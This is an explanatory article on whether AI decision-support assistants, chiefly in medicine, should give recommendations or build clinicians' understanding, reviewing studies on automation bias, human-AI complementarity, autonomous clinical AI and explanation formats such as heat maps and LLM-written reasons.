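# Should AI assistants for high-stakes decisions give answers or build understanding?

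## Two ways to support a decision

Decision support systems are computer programs that help a person make a judgement or choose a course of action. Early systems, in medicine and elsewhere, followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Later ones learned patterns from large sets of past cases, and many of the newest run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI models behind current chat assistants. In most serious uses, a person still makes the decision and is responsible for it. This decision maker may be a physician, an intelligence analyst or a government official.

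An AI assistant can support a decision in two ways. It can state a conclusion or recommendation, which the decision maker accepts or rejects. Or it can build understanding by supplying evidence, questions, critique or teaching, so that the decision maker can reach a conclusion and defend it.

### One patient, two assistants

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath. He has high blood pressure, a slight fever and swollen legs, and a surgeon replaced his knee three weeks ago. The doctor suspects heart failure, or possibly pneumonia.

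If the hospital has an answer-giving assistant, the top of the patient's record shows an 80 per cent probability of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and recommends ordering a CT scan and starting a blood thinner. Underneath are the findings that most influenced that output, which are the recent surgery, the low oxygen and the fast pulse. She had not been thinking of a clot, and she takes a few seconds to agree or disagree.

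With an understanding-building assistant, she enters her own two candidates, and the screen lists the evidence for and against each. The blood pressure and swollen legs support heart failure, but the level of the hormone that a strained heart releases is normal, and the left leg is much more swollen than the right. The fever supports pneumonia, but the chest X-ray is clear. Neither candidate fits well, so she asks herself what else could leave a man breathless with a clear X-ray and one very swollen leg three weeks after an operation, and she thinks of a clot on her own. This takes several minutes. If she is tired or new to the job, she may not think of it at all, because an assistant that only comments on the doctor's candidates will never suggest one she has missed.

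If the 80 per cent estimate is well calibrated, however, one such patient in five has something other than a clot. In those cases, the answer-giving assistant shows the doctor little to warn her, because everything it lists supports a clot. The doctor with the other assistant is already in the habit of looking at what does not fit.

The contrast comes from a thought experiment in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* by the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) about two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have a record of excellent judgement. Bluster always gives you an opinion, even when unsure, and then the reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are proposing, offers evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives you an answer. When Miller asked the audience at a talk to choose between them, three people out of more than a hundred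 preferred Bluster. He argues that nearly all AI decision support is nonetheless built like Bluster, and he proposes a design more like Prudence, called evaluative AI, which a later section examines.

A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence of anything beyond what that audience liked. Miller also does not say how much better than you the two friends are. If Bluster is right 99 times in 100 and you are right 70 times, Prudence's restraint may lead to many avoidable mistakes. Miller accepts Bluster's approach when the stakes are low, time is short, or an organisation must make decisions in bulk. He recommends Prudence for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up rarely, when a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

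### A scale with many points on it

Real systems seldom match either friend exactly. A standard way to place them is the scheme of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which divides the work behind a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the breathless man's case the division looks roughly like this:

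| Stage | The work | Answer-giving assistant | Understanding-building assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pulling test results and history from the record | System | System |
| Analysing it | Working out what the findings point to | System | System sorts the evidence, doctor weighs it |
| Choosing | Settling on what to do | System proposes, doctor accepts or rejects | Doctor |
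| Acting | Ordering the scan, giving the drug | Doctor and staff | Doctor and staff |

The two assistants do the same work at the first stage and leave the same work to people at the last, so they differ only in between. Even there, the division of work between the system and people can vary. For example, a hospital could let a system produce the diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor.

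Parasuraman and his co-authors also gave a ten-level scale for how much of a task the machine takes over. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At the next levels, the machine lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At the highest, it decides and acts without consulting anybody. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) places the familiar arrangement, in which a person agrees or disagrees with a recommendation, at level four. It criticises the researchers behind a group of studies for starting at levels four and five without first asking which parts of the task users wanted automated.

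*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) uses a coarser scale for medicine. Under autonomy, the system does the task and people at most monitor it. Under assistance, it produces clues, diagnoses or recommendations for people to review. Under augmentation, the person does the task and the system supports their thinking, for example by laying out possible choices with the good and bad consequences of each. The researchers consider "decision support" a misnomer for most current medical AI, because it gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. They think automation can work well where a problem is well defined, has one best solution and arises in a stable setting, but much of clinical medicine does not meet these conditions. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction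 to infection whose very definition is disputed.

A single scale also hides that one screen can offer several kinds of help at once. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat an assistant as a collection of separate pieces of information, each of which may influence the decision maker's thinking differently. They built eight such cues for sepsis treatment, including unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended plan, and watched 25 physicians reason aloud with different combinations. On this view, a recommendation is one cue that a designer can include or leave out.

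In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children and a short time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came with no AI, some with a running summary of the patient's findings, and some with the summary plus a recommendation at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. With both the summary and the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds with no AI. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but the margin of error (0.79 to 1.98) includes no effect. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant either, so the experiment supports using the summary and recommendation together over no AI, but doesn't settle whether adding the recommendation helps.

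### Understanding the problem and understanding the system

"Understanding" can mean two things here. The doctor has to work out what is wrong with her patient and whether the output on her screen is any good. Miller describes these as two separate pieces of reasoning. The first explains symptoms, with diseases as the hypotheses, and the second explains an output, with hypotheses about the data and computation that produced it. Miller complains that explainable AI, the family of methods for showing how a model reached its output, mostly supports the second, while the doctor's main job is the patient.

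*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends changing a patient's dose and displays a score for each input (age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15). The scores indicate how far each input pushed the output up or down. A nurse can learn something about the model from them, but not why kidney function should affect the dose. Meske and colleagues want systems, most likely LLMs, that address the question "Why does this make sense?" in the practitioner's own terms.

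That could fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the model recommended the lower dose because somebody had mistyped the patient's weight, and the LLM wrote a fluent, medically correct paragraph about weak kidneys clearing drugs slowly. The nurse would know more about kidneys but understand the system no better, and the paragraph might stop her from checking the weight. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to keep such explanations faithful to what the system did.

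People do not always need to understand the system in detail. Sokol and colleagues point out that doctors rely on MRI scans without knowing the physics, because manufacturers, regulators and trained technicians take responsibility for making sure the machine works. An AI assistant could in principle earn the same trust. Until it does, its users have to do more of the checking themselves.

### Terms for reliance, confidence and skill

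Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate both from trust, because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still use it because there is no alternative. The goal is for people to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. An overall accuracy score does not show whether they can, because someone who always follows an accurate system will score well without judging the advice at all. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so findings about reliance should be applied to experienced professionals with some caution.

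In the trauma experiment, experts made both errors. In 66 decisions, a clinician had already picked the wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared. The clinician switched to the right answer in 15 of them and stayed wrong in 51. After an incorrect recommendation, clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice and kept a right answer 29 times. They had often made up their minds before the recommendation appeared, which probably made them less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

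Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own evidence or judgement. It is one cause of overreliance, but a doctor may also follow a wrong output because she has forty seconds to decide and no way to check it.

Calibration is how closely the stated confidence of a person or system matches how often they are right. If a system gives a hundred diagnoses with 80 per cent confidence and about eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. A doctor who feels certain but is right two times in three is badly calibrated, even if the system is well calibrated.

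Complementarity is the result when person and system together do better than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal condition. If L stands for loss, a measure of how much error someone makes on a set of cases, then complementarity requires

L(team) < min(L(person), L(system)).

This is a demanding standard. Say a doctor is right in 80 cases out of 100, the system in 90, and the doctor using the system in 87. The system has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have made fewer mistakes using the system alone. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), summarised in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), found the same pattern on average. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working separately. When the AI was better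 than the person, adding the person often lowered performance, which is a serious argument for simply taking the AI's answer.

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with assistance. Human oversight means having a person responsible for noticing and correcting a system's errors, with the power to do so. Some laws now require it. Deskilling threatens oversight because a doctor who can no longer diagnose a clot herself is less likely to notice when the system gets the diagnosis wrong.

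### Four yardsticks

Users' preferences are a doubtful guide to which design is better. One intensive-care doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and wanted to see the data instead. In the trauma experiment, clinicians ranked the display with recommendations best overall, although twelve of them ignored the recommendations. Four other measures are more useful.

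One measure is how many decisions come out right while the assistant is in use. Another is how many of the system's errors the person corrects. The person who does better on one measure can do worse on the other. Suppose again that the system is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor who always follows it gets 90 cases right and catches none of its ten errors. A colleague who catches five of the ten, but wrongly overrules the system in eight other cases, gets 87 right. The first doctor is more accurate, but if the system later gets worse without anybody noticing, the hospital will need more doctors like the colleague, who catch some of its errors.

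Later skill is what a person can do once the assistant is gone. Most evaluations never measure it, because that requires a further test without the assistant. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) makes it an explicit design goal, alongside better decisions in the moment.

The last yardstick is whether decision makers can give a patient, a colleague or a court their own reasons for a decision. Sokol and colleagues argue that responsibility stays clearly with people when AI supplies supporting information, but becomes hard to assign when an algorithm makes the decision. Doctors can feel pressure to follow a recommendation even when they are free to refuse it. Participants in the trauma study worried that going against the system could lose them their team's trust or get them into legal trouble. But good decision makers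 cannot always give reasons for their decisions. Sokol and colleagues cite neonatal intensive care nurses who correctly identified babies developing dangerous infections before the blood results were known, and could not explain how. Researchers had to take the nurses back through individual cases to find the signs they were responding to, some of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then turned those signs into a training programme for other staff.

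## What people do with an answer

A doctor who sees an 80 per cent probability of a clot at the top of a record can accept it or ignore it, but she can also move part of the way towards it. Researchers who study advice measure that movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Say she put the chance of a clot at 30 per cent before she saw the screen and at 45 per cent afterwards. The advice was 50 points above her first estimate and she moved 15 points towards it, so its weight was 15/50, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it whole. The measure needs a first estimate, so it does not work for a doctor who reads the output before forming her own view.

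How much weight she ought to give depends on which of the two tends to be closer to the truth. If neither leans consistently high or low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that keeps the average squared error smallest is

P² / (P² + S²)

where P is the typical size of the person's error and S is the typical size of the system's. If the two are equally good, she should go halfway. If her errors are usually twice as large, the ideal weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and 0.3 is far too little. People do tend to err in this direction. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, cite earlier research in which people often discounted advice relative to their own judgement when they were free to choose.

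The average weight people give a system's answer can mislead, though. One doctor may move 30 per cent of the way toward the system's figure every time, while another adopts it in three cases out of ten and ignores it in the rest. Both average 0.3. The second doctor will do very well if she picks the right three cases, but she would be better off without the system if she picks the wrong ones.

### When a human check helps

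In many decisions, a person can't move partway toward the system's answer. A doctor, for example, either orders a scan or doesn't. For these decisions, it is more useful to count how often people correct the system's mistakes and how often they replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Let the system be right with probability a. The person corrects a share c of its wrong answers and overturns a share w of its right ones. The two together are right when the system was right and the person left it alone, or when the system was wrong and the person fixed it:

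joint accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

This is better than the system alone only if it exceeds a. Subtracting a from both sides leaves (1 − a)c − aw > 0, which rearranges to

c/w > a/(1 − a).

A fairly good checker might correct 40 per cent of the errors and turn 5 per cent of the right answers into wrong ones. The ratio of these rates, c/w, is 0.4/0.05 = 8.

| System alone | c/w must exceed | System plus checker | Effect of the check |
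|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 81.25% | +6.25 points |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% | −0.5 points |
| 99% | 99 | 94.45% | −4.55 points |

The same person, checking with the same skill, improves the accuracy of the weakest system's answers and lowers that of the other two. She would break even with a system that is right about 89 per cent of the time. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, even someone who caught every error would lower its accuracy by overturning more than about 1 per cent of its right answers.

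Both c and w will change as systems improve. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which lowers c, but people may overrule a system less often once they have seen it do well, which lowers w. The formula compares the pair only with the system, so a doctor whose check fails this test may still be far more accurate with the system than alone.

### Doctors with a better model at hand

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. Half of the physicians had the usual digital references, and the other half also had GPT-4, then a leading LLM. Experts who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a margin of error from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out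 a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent.

Those doctors had a tool that did much better than they did, but it barely helped them. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The study did not test these explanations, but some later evidence fits them. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through difficult cases with LLMs. The clinicians entered plenty of detail about the patient but treated the model as a lookup tool. They skimmed the output for one thing that confirmed what they already thought, then moved on.

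GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It also did not hold for every kind of task, even with the same model. Rahdari and colleagues describe a 2025 trial, also by Goh's team, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, choosing which tests to order, which treatments to give and which risks to take. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and spent more time on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it, so they benefited from GPT-4 but did not measurably improve on it.

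In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, o1-preview, on the same cases. OpenAI had released it in September 2024. Its median score on the management cases was 89 per cent, against 41 per cent for the physicians with GPT-4 and 34 per cent for those with conventional resources. It scored 97 per cent on the six diagnostic cases from the 2024 trial, but the margin of error was too wide to show clearly that it did better than GPT-4 or the physicians.

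In addition to the written exercises, the researchers asked two attending physicians and the full o1 model to list likely diagnoses for 76 real emergency patients at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who or what had written them, and could hardly ever tell. The figures show how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

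| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This seems to conflict with a study described by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which LLMs were good at naming a final diagnosis once they had all the data, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80 per cent of the time. The two teams were probably grading different things. A list can contain the right diagnosis and still leave out others that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

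Both the model and the physicians in the emergency comparison worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside can also hear how the patient is breathing and see how frightened he looks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, and that nobody made real-time decisions or managed a patient. Brodeur and colleagues also never gave o1 to the doctors. Their results give a value for a but not for c or w, and newer models have since overtaken o1.

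### When the answer is wrong

Experiments with deliberate errors come closer to measuring c. In the best-known one, which Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

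When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced radiologists 24.8 per cent and very experienced radiologists 45.5 per cent.

The pretend system was right in 28 of 40 cases, so in the formula a is 0.7 and c/w has to exceed 2.33. For the inexperienced readers, c is 0.198 and w is 0.203 (they missed the correct category in 20.3 per cent of the cases where the suggestion was right). Their ratio is just under 1, and their joint accuracy is about 62 per cent. The moderately experienced readers reach about 64 per cent. Only the very experienced readers, at about 71 per cent, do better than the 70 per cent they would have got by copying every suggestion.

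The experiment shows that even experts will follow bad advice, but it doesn't show how often they do so in a clinic. Real screening systems are wrong far less than 30 per cent of the time, and nobody's health depended on the readings in the experiment. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial (covered in a later section), AI support increased the number of cancers found.

An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag a problem, and unlike a wrong flag, a missing one gives people nothing specific to check and disagree with. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The estimate is rough, because the study had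 only ten readers and a test set full of unusual errors, but a fall of that size is worrying.

One possible remedy is to teach doctors about AI's faults. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

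Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These figures average over all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the differences there were about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

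Part of the problem may have little to do with AI. Gaube and colleagues showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine chest X-rays and advice that human experts had written. They labelled some of it as coming from an AI system and the rest as coming from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the "AI" advice as worse, but bad advice lowered accuracy in both groups, and the label made no significant difference to how accurate they were.

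Individual doctors also differed widely. Each saw two cases with wrong advice. About 28 per cent of the radiologists got both wrong, and another 28 per cent got both right. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent got both wrong and 17 per cent got both right. Two cases are too few to judge any one doctor, but c evidently varies a lot from person to person. Years of experience did not predict who would follow the bad advice. A hospital that relies on a doctor to check its system may get very different protection depending on who is on shift.

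Evidence from real clinics is somewhat more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's help with those of physicians who had not, and could not tell them apart at better than chance. They take this as evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but the same result would be expected if the physicians had mostly ignored the chatbot.

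### Across hundreds of experiments

The result of a single trial depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reduces that problem by pooling 370 results, though most came from experiments with older kinds of AI. Each result is a standardised difference, g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium-sized gain, but did worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

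The average combines different results for different kinds of task. In decision tasks, such as classifying an image or choosing a diagnosis, people and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone. There were gains in creative tasks, such as writing a text. A likely reason is that people and systems can divide creative work, with one drafting and the other revising, whereas in a decision they usually produce competing answers to the same question and someone has to choose between them.

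The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination improved on both. The losses came when the AI was better, as the formula predicts, because a/(1 − a) rises steeply as the system improves. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a typical case from the meta-analysis, in which people alone were 55 per cent accurate, people with the AI 69 per cent, and the AI alone 73 per cent.

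*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and her co-authors found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have been a sign that newer systems were easier to work with.

It probably wasn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost entirely different studies. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, slightly more than before. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this correlation might reflect other features of those experiments.

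AI agents did nearly all the work of finding, reading and coding the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so individual entries may be wrong. Results also varied widely between experiments, and an average over medicine, programming and creative writing is weak evidence about any one hospital. Still, the two analyses agree closely. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, also reports that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is rare.

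The most interesting exception is help given through conversation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an LLM. Alone, people answered 55.5 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 71 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points, to above the model's own. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 39 per cent right alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers.

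Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not reply to it. They benefited almost only on questions the AI got right, and on every question it got wrong they did worse than people with no AI. Overall, they achieved between 21 and 38 per cent of the improvement possible for someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgement.

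This suggests that a conversation can help more than a bare answer, because people can question the system, notice flaws in its reasoning, and combine its ideas with their own. But the two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, so the conversation may not explain the whole gap. Having the option of a conversation is also not enough, since the physicians in the 2024 trial could talk to GPT-4 as much as they liked.

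### Leaving the decision to the system

If people add so little to a system that is better than they are, it may be best to let the system work without them. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. They expect AI alone to surpass physicians, with or without AI, at tasks such as taking a patient's history, making a diagnosis and managing chronic disease, and they think it could be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

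*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites the 2024 meta-analysis and a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. It also cites a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who had a voice-based AI adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. The article gives two reasons to expect human checking to get worse. People, especially experts, distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, which raises w. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skill, which lowers c.

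Neal and Vinod Khosla, two of the paper's four authors, have financial interests in companies that would profit from autonomous medical AI. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but their central argument follows from the arithmetic, whoever makes it. The argument already describes practice in a few narrow tasks. Sánchez cites a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for retinal damage and gives its result without a specialist's review. In 900 patients, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. These results met targets agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration.

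John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that people who arrive at an emergency room with chest pain would not want an LLM to treat them. This is a weak argument, because someone with chest pain should want whichever option is least likely to miss a heart attack, and that might be the LLM.

But chest pain does show a real gap in the case for autonomy, because average accuracy treats every mistake alike. In the earlier example, the system is right 99 per cent of the time and the checker catches 40 per cent of its errors. In 1,000 patients, the system makes 10 mistakes, and the checker fixes 4 of them but spoils about 50 right answers. Her checking does more harm than good if all mistakes are equally bad, but it is worthwhile if she catches 4 missed heart attacks and causes 50 unnecessary blood tests. Suppose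 an error she fixes does k times as much harm as one she introduces. If a is the system's accuracy, c is the share of its errors she fixes and w is the share of its right answers she spoils, checking is worthwhile when k × c/w exceeds a/(1 − a). Here, k must be greater than about 12.

A model's average score can hide how well it avoids the most serious errors. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, o1-preview got a perfect score for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses on 20 teaching cases, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But it did not list a significantly larger share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses (the ones that are dangerous to overlook) at triage than the physicians did. The physicians were not significantly better either, so the result doesn't show that a human check would have caught what the model missed.

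Rare errors are also hard to find by testing. If a system makes no catastrophic mistakes in 76 patients, its true rate could still be almost 4 per cent, by the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence. Researchers would need about 3,000 patients without one to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

A hospital may not know how accurate its system is on average. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. The doctors who used it saw one alert at a time and could not work out these error rates. Keeping doctors involved did not help those patients, although removing them would not have helped either.

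Accurate answers may also fail to make patients healthier. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the *JAMA* essay, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an LLM-based assistant helped clinicians document diagnoses and treatment plans better but did not change how often treatment failed. Before anyone replaces clinicians with AI, Ranji wants comparisons that follow real patients and measure their outcomes. Such trials would need a group of patients treated by AI alone, which current liability and payment rules make difficult to arrange.

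## What an explanation adds

One compromise between the two designs is to give the answer with reasons. If the doctor can see why a system suspects a clot, she may learn something about her patient and notice when the reasons are bad. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

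Explanations usually take one of four forms. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. A display of similar cases shows other images with the same diagnosis next to the new one. Feature weights are scores for each input, like those the nurse saw in the earlier dosing example. An LLM can also write a paragraph of reasons in ordinary language.

### Heat maps from a biased model

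In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states a series of cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause. They did two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

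One of the biased models gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so this should have been among the easiest model faults to catch.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each kind of help.

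| Source of the predictions | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only about 2.3 points, and the margin of error (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. They may have helped a little, but even at the top of that range, more than a third of the damage would remain.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model detected there. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the collarbone has to work out that the model may be responding to age, and that this is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. Even if she does, she knows only that the prediction is unreliable. She still has to read the X-ray and make the diagnosis herself, as she would have without the AI.

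Explanations like these are more useful to someone inspecting the model as a whole. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The visits did predict death, but the model could be badly wrong in a hospital with different customs. A developer who sees that a priest's visit carries a large weight can fix the model before anyone uses it, while a doctor with one patient and a few minutes is much less able to do so.

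### Fluent reasons for experts and beginners

Heat maps need a lot of interpretation, so an explanation in plain words might work better. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared several forms of explanation in two experiments on skin disease. All participants saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a paragraph from an LLM.

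In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12 and raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The next table breaks down this change in percentage points.

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
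|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM prose | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if they mainly made people more willing to agree. The overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, LLM prose did significantly more harm than a diagnosis with no explanation.

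That can still improve accuracy overall. Compared with a bare diagnosis, LLM prose raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy, the prose helps on balance when 4.8a > 6.5(1 − a), or when the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time. (This assumes that people would defer to a worse AI just as readily.) So an organisation that has a good model and cares only about total accuracy might reasonably choose the most persuasive explanation. But the explanation would then serve as an instruction to follow the AI, and anyone who had copied every diagnosis would have scored 83.3 per cent.

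The LLM was persuasive partly because of how the researchers set it up. One model made the diagnosis, and a separate LLM, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. When the first model mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed to features that fitted melanoma, such as mismatched halves. It rarely invented features, but it often relied on ambiguous or only partly present ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

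The 153 primary care physicians in the second experiment had a much harder task. They had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each image, which could show any of 34 conditions. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5 per cent of cases. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest (25.8 points) with the prediction alone and smallest (17.7) with an explanation written by an LLM.

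The physicians therefore did best with no explanation, but the 8.1-point gap is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 20.7 points worse with LLM prose to 4.4 points better, so the safer conclusion is that the explanations gave physicians no detectable help in finding the right diagnosis.

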